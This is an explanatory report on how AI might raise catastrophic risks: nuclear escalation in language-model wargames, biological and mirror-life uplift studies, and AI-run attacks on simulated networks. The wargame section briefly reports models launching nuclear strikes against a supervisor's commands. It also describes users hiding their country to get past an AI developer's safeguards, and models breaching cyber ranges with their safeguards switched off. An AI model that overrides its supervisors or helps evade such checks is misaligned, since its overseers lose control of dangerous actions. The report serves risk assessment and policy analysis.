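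AI could also raise the risk by working well. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so states hide missiles in submarines and on trucks. AI could help find them by searching satellite images and sonar recordings. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. About ten would survive, and the attacker would have almost no chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each launcher rose to 99%, the chance of destroying all of them would be 37%.

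That might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, and its enemy might launch early for fear of losing its weapons. A mistaken belief that AI can find the launchers could have the same effect. However, the attacker in this example would still face a 63% chance of retaliation, and the other side could add decoys or move its launchers more often.

Forged evidence could mislead leaders too. AI makes it easier to fake a recording of a general ordering an attack, and intruders who tampered with a sensor could feed false data to an otherwise sound AI system. Intelligence staff can check a recording against other sources, and corrupting satellites and radars at the same time would be harder than corrupting one sensor. A forgery would be most dangerous if it confirmed what leaders already feared and they had no time to check it. False alarms have happened repeatedly, but the arguments about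 AI advice, detection and forgery rest mostly on reasoning rather than past events.

### Wargames played by language models

Researchers can't observe AI advising a leader in a nuclear crisis, so they have language models play wargames. Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early experiment on five models that are now several generations old. In each game, a single model played all eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, the countries chose from 27 actions, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games began in peace, and others began after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and arms races tended to develop, but the models rarely used nuclear weapons.

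The review *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later experiment with 12 newer models in which AI launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found far more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

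In 95% of the games, at least one side fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which could destroy an enemy's cities. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
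|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one. Such escalations occurred in 86% of games. Jacobs reports that they went beyond what the models' own reasoning supported, but the simulation had inserted them at random.

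GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. When one side used tactical weapons, the other backed down only 18% of the time.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that a game's objectives may affect escalation more than the choice of model does. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players avoided war, and did so again when one country, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after Red was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and the players wrote their own moves instead of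 choosing from a list, so the study can't show which difference from Payne's games mattered. Other analysts blame escalation on the models' training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

The language used can also change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93%, while adding one to reason in Japanese to the same English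 prompt produced a rate of 37%. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended launching in at least 83% of runs in every language and scenario.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger test, with eight models and 380,560 answers to multiple-choice questions. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model, but each model chose to use them in less than 2%. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of threats or use for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The country the model was advising made a larger difference, with an average rate of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

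Part of the gap between nuclear use in 95% of games and in under 2% of answers arises because each game includes many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. Competition, deadlines and the goal of winning may explain much of the remaining gap.

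### From a text game to a command bunker

People in a real command system can doubt an AI's advice, telephone an ally, wait for another sensor reading or do nothing. Jensen and colleagues left most of these options out of their main test. In a small follow-up, they let the models reject the listed choices, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the topics tested, the alternatives they gave tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

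Models have nothing at stake in a simulated war, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But League and Dawson point out that wargames also push human players towards action, so some of the models' aggression may come from the format. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

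These experiments are also poor evidence that AI is safe. A model that never fires a weapon in a game could still pass on a false warning, or persuade an officer that an enemy's submarines are easy to find. The finding most relevant to real advice is that the answers are unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked models the same question about escalation five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed in 43% of cases. In 24%, the models chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Two aides who asked the same system the same question could therefore bring a president opposite recommendations.

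Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary by the company that helped run the test, warns against reading the results as a verdict on any one model. AI advice would cause a war only if a leader followed a recommendation to launch and would not have launched without it. None of these experiments measured how often that would happen. Zhao says major powers already use AI in wargames, but it is uncertain how much they use it in real military decisions.

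### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared, in varying terms, that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the seven as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had made this statement, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) adds that the two leaders called for prudence in developing military AI. Two months earlier, 60 of the roughly 100 countries at a summit in Seoul had adopted a similar promise, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*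 (2024) reports. Russia was not invited to the summit because of its invasion of Ukraine. Neither the Seoul document nor the Biden-Xi agreement is binding.

These promises cover the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the work that leads up to it. A government could keep its promise while AI classified the warning, estimated how many enemy missiles a first strike would destroy and wrote the list of options. A president with six minutes to read an AI summary would still formally control the decision. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because satellites can count missile silos but can't inspect software. A rule against launching on evidence from a single sensor system would do more to prevent a war started by a false alarm.

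### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear war could also cause an abrupt ecological catastrophe through smoke. Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and many small fires might merge into a firestorm, which can lift soot high into the atmosphere. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. Scientists named this effect "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

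Crops would then fail even in countries far from the war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, predicts that land would cool quickly and rainfall would change within about two weeks. In the worst case, the light available to ocean plants and algae could fall by half. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet radiation, and hungry people might clear forests at lower latitudes for farmland. Unlike gradual warming, these changes would leave wild species and farmers little time to adapt.

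Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in 2022, using models of the climate, crops and fisheries. If a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, about 255 million people would be without food by the end of the second year. If 500 weapons of higher yield put 47 million tonnes there, 2.5 billion would be without food. A war between the United States and Russia that used 4,400 weapons and produced 150 million tonnes of soot could starve more than five billion. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food.

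Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise that high. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated an exchange of 100 weapons between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Climate scientists who had predicted a worse outcome replied that the team had assumed too little fuel for densely built cities, which made its simulated fires too weak. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still describes researchers as divided.

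The National Academies did not settle the dispute, because their committee ran no models of its own, did not link particular war scenarios to particular outcomes, and left out radioactive fallout. The committee found that uncertainty was greatest about fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond. Modern buildings burn differently from those of the 1940s, and nobody knows how well fire services would work after an attack.

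The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere depends on how much material burns, how much soot each tonne produces and what share of the soot rises high enough. The uncertainties in these factors multiply, so if each could be half or twice its central estimate, the total could range from one-eighth of the central estimate to eight times it.

The committee proposed that future studies model wars of up to 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario. The committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer reflects the world's stockpiles, and that countries would more likely fire about half of their weapons than all of them. But halving the soot would not necessarily halve the harm, because once the smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little extra sunlight.

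Xia and colleagues estimate that about 360 million people would die immediately in their US–Russian war scenario, less than half of the forecasters' threshold of a tenth of humanity. Whether such a war would cross that threshold therefore depends largely on the severity of the famine, which in turn depends on how much soot reached the stratosphere.

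## Could AI help release a pandemic or an organism that ecosystems cannot resist?

A pathogen copies itself in the people it infects, so a small group or a careless laboratory could in principle start a worldwide disaster, whereas a nuclear arsenal takes a state many years to build. Most of the concern about AI here is over uplift, which is how much more an AI system increases a person's ability to do a harmful task than other available help does.

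### From intent to outbreak

To cause a pandemic deliberately, someone has to want one, learn how to start it, acquire materials, make the pathogen in the laboratory and release it. The disease then has to spread faster than health services can respond. A laboratory accident involves no harmful intent, but the later stages are much the same.

| Stage | How AI might change it |
|---|---|
| Intent | Probably little, though an agent with a broad research goal might take a dangerous path that nobody requested |
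| Knowledge | Finds, combines and explains scattered research |
| Acquisition | Helps with planning, but cannot replace suppliers |
| Laboratory work | Helps to work out why an experiment failed |
| Release | Helps with planning |
| Spread | Design tools might alter how a pathogen behaves |
| Response | Helps defenders to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines |

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. The more immediate concern is that AI could make it easier for people to do these things.

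How much AI's help would matter depends on which stage it makes easier. For example, if an attacker had a 50% chance of learning enough, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and a 20% chance of completing the remaining steps, the overall chance of success would be 0.5%. If AI taught the attacker everything needed, that would only double to 1%, whereas raising the chance of laboratory success to 50% would increase it tenfold, to 5%.

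### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory stage directly. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading language models of summer 2025 with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless.

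Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This one-person difference doesn't show that AI made people worse at the tasks, and it is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

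The partial results mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% managed to keep human cells growing, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a modest reduction in success, no effect or a more than twofold increase. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers added it after the trial.

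The trial doesn't show what later models can do. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two of the eight weeks, and much more capable models have been released since. On the most technical task, the 2025 models often gave wrong answers that novices couldn't recognise as wrong, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

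In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and they could do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Real success rates would therefore be lower, with or without AI.

Most forecasters had expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

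### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that a lack of instructions was never the main obstacle, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. An example is recognising when cells look unhealthy. The trial partly supports them, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence despite having eight weeks and a fully stocked laboratory.

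But more than half of the internet-only group kept their cells alive, a task that experts had thought people needed a mentor to learn. Nine novices also completed the whole core sequence, so a lack of training stops most people, though not all. A trial of novices can't measure how much AI would help an experienced biologist, who already has these skills.

Automation could also reduce the need for skill. Some companies run cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments. NTI's *Risky Business*, a review of trends in AI and biology, finds that such services remove the need for years of hands-on training and may allow fully automated research within a decade. However, these companies can also check customers and refuse orders, a safeguard that would be missing if an attacker worked in a private laboratory.

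### Known weapons and new ones

AI developers judge uplift themselves before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists even a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

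Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached, but not CB-2. The CB-1 decision is partly a precaution, because the company finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has reached that threshold. The decision is compatible with the trial's null result because Mythos 5.1 is a year newer than the models in the trial, and Anthropic's published tests measure knowledge, planning and design rather than hands-on laboratory work.

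Anthropic found that in work on new weapons, the model produced few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biologists who tried to plan disasters with it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, meaning that it saved experts time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading expert.

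The margin may be narrow. In a defensive exercise, teams used AI to plan a response to an imaginary crop disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists. In June, Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 for the earlier Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, points out that the decision depends heavily on tests run by people, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

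In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published by War on the Rocks, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks and could help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. But the researcher also argues that the tools can't invent a virus from nothing and that nobody can manufacture one without essential supplies.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have supported biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). The company described five cases in which users had hidden which country they were in. The retired virologist Marc Eloit, quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*, saw nothing in them that people couldn't have achieved without AI, though he thought AI made the work possible for more people. The cases are good evidence that people seek AI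 help with such research, but they don't show whether the users intended harm or how much the model would have helped.

### What experts think the yearly risk is

The most detailed estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

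| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

If each rate stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at 0.3% a year and 14% at 1.5%. These are not probabilities of a global catastrophe, however. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would fall far short of Bostrom and Ćirković's 10 million deaths, and the forecasters' threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 8,000 times as high. (Whether a disease could kill everyone is a further question again.)

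Experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026, though most did not expect it to pass until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best of five teams of virologists by April 2025.

The experts were probably treating a high test score as a sign that AI could give people practical help. But o3 was one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, where it gave novices no clear advantage, so we shouldn't conclude that the real risk rose to 1.5% that month. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after forecasters learned the trial's results. That survey also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, and accidents as well as attacks.

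The forecasters would move their estimate of the yearly risk back up, to 0.7%, if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their estimate would only roughly double, despite the fivefold difference in success rates, presumably because an attacker would still have to complete all the other stages.

### Defences against a pandemic

In the 2025 survey, experts' median estimates implied that safeguards would remove most of the risk added by AI. AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a virus raised the median estimate by 0.95 percentage points, and safeguards lowered it by 0.85 points. The experts assumed that companies would keep their most advanced models under their own control and make them hard to trick into giving dangerous help. They also assumed that major economies would require makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

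Each of these assumptions could fail. Anyone who can download a model can try to remove its safeguards, and an attacker refused by one DNA supplier may find another that doesn't check. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US Congress for stricter legal control of DNA orders, according to Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI und Claude im Biolabor*. RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers, from restricted access to AI tools to a strong response after an attack.

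The last layer, rapid testing and vaccine production, would help against a natural virus, a laboratory leak or an attack. The War on the Rocks essay treats the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses as the foundation of defence against AI-assisted ones. AI could improve this layer too. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has founded an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up work on vaccines and medicines.

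### Bacteria in mirror image

Mirror bacteria, which do not currently exist, worry biologists more than any other organism as a threat to whole ecosystems and not only to people.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mainly uses one form of each. For example, its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the reversed form of every such molecule. No existing organism could evolve into one, so people would have to build it.

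In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Their first concern was that infection with these bacteria might be dangerous to an "unusually broad" range of hosts, including people, other animals and plants (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and some of the 38, writing in Think Global Health, compare the problem to putting a left hand into a right-handed glove. Mirror proteins, for instance, do not reliably trigger antibodies.

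Their second concern was that nothing in the wild would keep the bacteria in check. Viruses kill huge numbers of ordinary bacteria, and amoebae eat many more, but both rely on molecules that might not fit a mirror bacterium's. Resistance to viruses was once a reason to want mirror bacteria, because drug companies use bacteria to make medicines and a virus can ruin a whole batch. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, used to work towards making mirror cells. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she said that the properties that drew researchers to the field are the ones that now frighten them.

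Whether mirror bacteria would take over depends on how their growth compares with their losses. Nobody knows the real rates, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Ordinary soil bacteria might grow by 10% a day and lose 10% a day to predators and other causes, so their numbers stay steady. Suppose a mirror species grew by only 1% a day, because much of the food around it had the wrong handedness, but lost only 0.2%. Its numbers would double about every three months and rise roughly two-million-fold in five years. If starvation and competition raised its losses to 1.2% a day, it would die out.

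Doubters can therefore accept that predators would ignore mirror bacteria and still question whether a catastrophe would follow. British government science advisers have pointed out that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). There is no mirror organism to study, so the 38 scientists based their case on experiments with single mirror molecules and on knowledge of ordinary bacteria.

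The harm might also be slower than a pandemic, but the release would still be a tipping point. In the invented example, the damage would take years to become obvious, and by then the bacteria could be too widespread to remove. Doctors might eventually have mirror versions of antibiotics for patients, but nobody could treat the world's forests and wild animals.

### How far away mirror life is, and what AI might change

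Chemists have made some mirror proteins and pieces of mirror DNA, but a living cell needs many parts that work together. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes mirror life as "strictly hypothetical". According to a commonly cited estimate, a mirror organism is at least a decade away and would require major breakthroughs and heavy investment. Press reports credit this estimate either to the World Health Organization or to the UN's scientific advisers. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that many scientists expect mirror life to become possible eventually.

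AI could bring that date forward by designing molecules and planning experiments. If design work took up half of a ten-year programme and AI made it five times faster, the programme would take six years. Building and testing the parts would still take five of those years, unless automated laboratories sped them up too. For now only a well-funded team of experts could attempt the work, so help for such a team, which is the kind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes, would matter much more than help for novices.

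If mirror life is still a long way off, there is also time to prevent anyone from creating it. KZ24 News reports that RAND proposed a strategy in July 2026 for stopping anyone, anywhere, from doing so, and that The Economist has called for countries to refuse funding, monitor orders of unusual components and limit AI systems that could help. Most scientists in the debate do not want to ban individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines.

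Detection is at an earlier stage. Researchers at Strathclyde and Durham universities have proposed identifying mirror organisms by the way light spirals as it leaves a stained sample, as Nield describes in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. They haven't tested the method, but they could start with ordinary cells, without first making a mirror organism. A working detector could catch a leak while it was still confined to one building, but would be much less useful once the bacteria were in soil or rivers.

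## Could failures in shared digital systems bring down the services people live on?

A faulty software update can reach millions of machines within an hour, including some that run power grids, hospitals, banks and food warehouses. AI could contribute to a failure by helping an attacker, by writing flawed code, or by making the same mistake everywhere a given model is used. The harm would depend on how long the services stayed down and whether one outage caused others.

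### How a software fault can stop the water

Organisations with no contact with each other can fail together because they use the same product, as farms could if they all followed one AI adviser. A failure can also cascade, spreading from one system to others that depend on it. Water companies need electricity for their pumps. Card payments need electricity and data links. Supermarkets hold only a few days' stock of many foods. They use software to order more, and the lorries that deliver it need fuel from electric pumps. Hospitals need power, water, supplies and staff who can get to work. Some services depend on each other. Phone masts need electricity, and engineers need phones to coordinate repairs to the grid.

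Back-up supplies keep services running for a while after a failure, and an invented example shows how much that time matters. Suppose a software fault cuts off a city's power. The phone network has batteries for 8 hours, and the water towers hold enough for 12 hours. The hospital has generator fuel for 48 hours and enough stored water to last 24 hours after the taps run dry. If the phones fail, the engineers restoring power work at a quarter of their normal speed.

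| Repair work needed | Phone batteries last | Power returns | Taps are dry for | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 8 hours | Hour 6 | No time | Copes |
| 10 hours | 8 hours | Hour 16 | 4 hours | Copes |
| 20 hours | 8 hours | Hour 56 | 44 hours | Has no water from hour 36 and no power from hour 48 |
| 20 hours | 24 hours | Hour 20 | 8 hours | Copes |

When the repair needs 20 hours of work, the engineers finish 8 before the phones fail, and the other 12 take 48 hours, so the blackout lasts 56 hours. That is three and a half times as long as the blackout from a 10-hour repair, for twice the work. Tripling the phones' battery life would shorten the blackout almost as much as halving the repair work.

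### Three real failures

On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used an automated program to sell American stock-market futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the futures and quickly resold them, which raised the volume and made the firm's program sell faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9%, and roughly $1 trillion of share value had been lost. An automatic rule then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about 20 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

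On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Nearly all the computers were working again within ten days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the largest American companies' direct losses at $5.4 billion.

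In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, a software bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and operators did not realise for more than an hour that power lines were failing. The final cascade took only minutes and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some for up to four days. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and epidemiologists estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Automatic switches had disconnected most lines and power stations before they suffered serious damage, so crews could restart the grid with help from hydroelectric plants and neighbouring areas that still had power.

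All of these events were far smaller than a global catastrophe. Even $10 billion is a thousandth of the $10 trillion in Bostrom and Ćirković's example, and the 10 million deaths in that example are more than 100,000 times the estimated death toll in New York.

Longer blackouts kill more people. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some homes had no electricity for eleven months, and researchers estimated 2,975 extra deaths over about the first five months, among about 3.3 million people. At that rate, a disaster would have to affect 11 billion people, more than are now alive, to kill 10 million. The comparison is imperfect because the toll includes deaths from the storm itself, and the island received fuel, food and engineers from outside. In a worldwide blackout, no outside help would be available, so the death rate could be much higher.

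An attacker could also make recovery harder than it was in 2003 or 2024 by damaging equipment that takes months to replace or by striking again during repairs. Whether AI makes such an attack more likely depends partly on how well it can break into networks.

### What AI has done in simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Across its attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

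A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office computers. The May results in the table come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

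| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company) | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better-protected company) | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

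Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers gave the simulation stronger security and planted no route for an attacker to find. They spent five months on it, and an AI model solved it the first time they used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which excludes one GPT-6 Astra run cut short by an unrelated technical fault.

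Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took about 15 hours. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. It was small, with no real users or cloud services, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

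Despite its name, Zero Energy represents a research company and includes no turbines, pumps or other industrial equipment. The task was to gain control of some of the company's computers. Cooling Tower is closer to a utility, but AISI describes both of its earlier ranges as small and undefended. None of the tests measured how long a real service would stay down or how quickly crews could restore it by hand. In the city example, the tests are relevant to whether the fault happens, but not to how long the repair takes or how long the batteries last.

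Many real networks may also be less secure than Zero Energy, according to Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose comments are reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He cautions that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The tests are strong evidence that AI can now do skilled work for an attacker cheaply, but much weaker evidence that it could damage essential services.

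### Attackers, defenders and hurried repairs

Warnings of a large cyberattack increased in late 2026. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that AI companies were preparing for worst-case scenarios. According to InternetUA's summary of the article, the most common scenario was a cyberattack that disrupted banks, the internet or even power and water, and interviewees expected such an attack within 6 to 12 months. Inc. Russia reports that the investment firm Bridgewater allows for a one-in-three chance that a cyberattack will destabilise the economy within a year.

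Most of these warnings concern severe disruption rather than millions of deaths. Specialists cited by Inc. Russia thought that blacking out a whole region would probably take the resources of a state. They also noted that the United States has thousands of separate electricity companies, which could confine an attack to one area. This protection would be weaker if the companies all used the same vulnerable software.

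A cyberattack in November 2026 caused a serious but contained failure at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the country's benefits and state pensions. Some online services went down, but regular payments continued, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though investigators had not finished their work. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reports that the website for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, returned after six days, and that phone lines and local offices stayed open throughout.

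The NCSC had already seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though the weaknesses they exploited were not new. This uplift differs from that in the biological case because it lets attackers who already have the skill try many more targets.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI used AI to search its own cloud systems for mistakes and fixed the ones it found. The results were most useful where engineers put in more effort themselves. A defender has lawful access to the whole system and can repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. But the defender has to repair every serious weakness, because an attacker may need only one.

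Suppose AI finds 100 weaknesses in a utility's computers and the staff can repair 10 a day. If attackers get an equally good model three days later, 70 weaknesses remain, whereas a ten-day head start would leave none. Head starts seem to be getting shorter. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that a rival model nearly matched Mythos Preview within about a month. AISI also found that freely downloadable models, which used to trail the leading ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, had narrowed the gap, although its comparison did not cover the jump in ability with Mythos Preview.

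Hurried security fixes can cause outages. CrowdStrike's faulty update was a security measure. Inc. Russia reports that a series of outages in November 2026 affected Microsoft, American air traffic and the bank Chase, and that most of them apparently came from efforts to protect systems, not from attacks. A company that tests each update on a few machines first will stay vulnerable for longer, but it is less likely to crash all its computers at once. AI may therefore strengthen defence overall and still make some kinds of outage more common.

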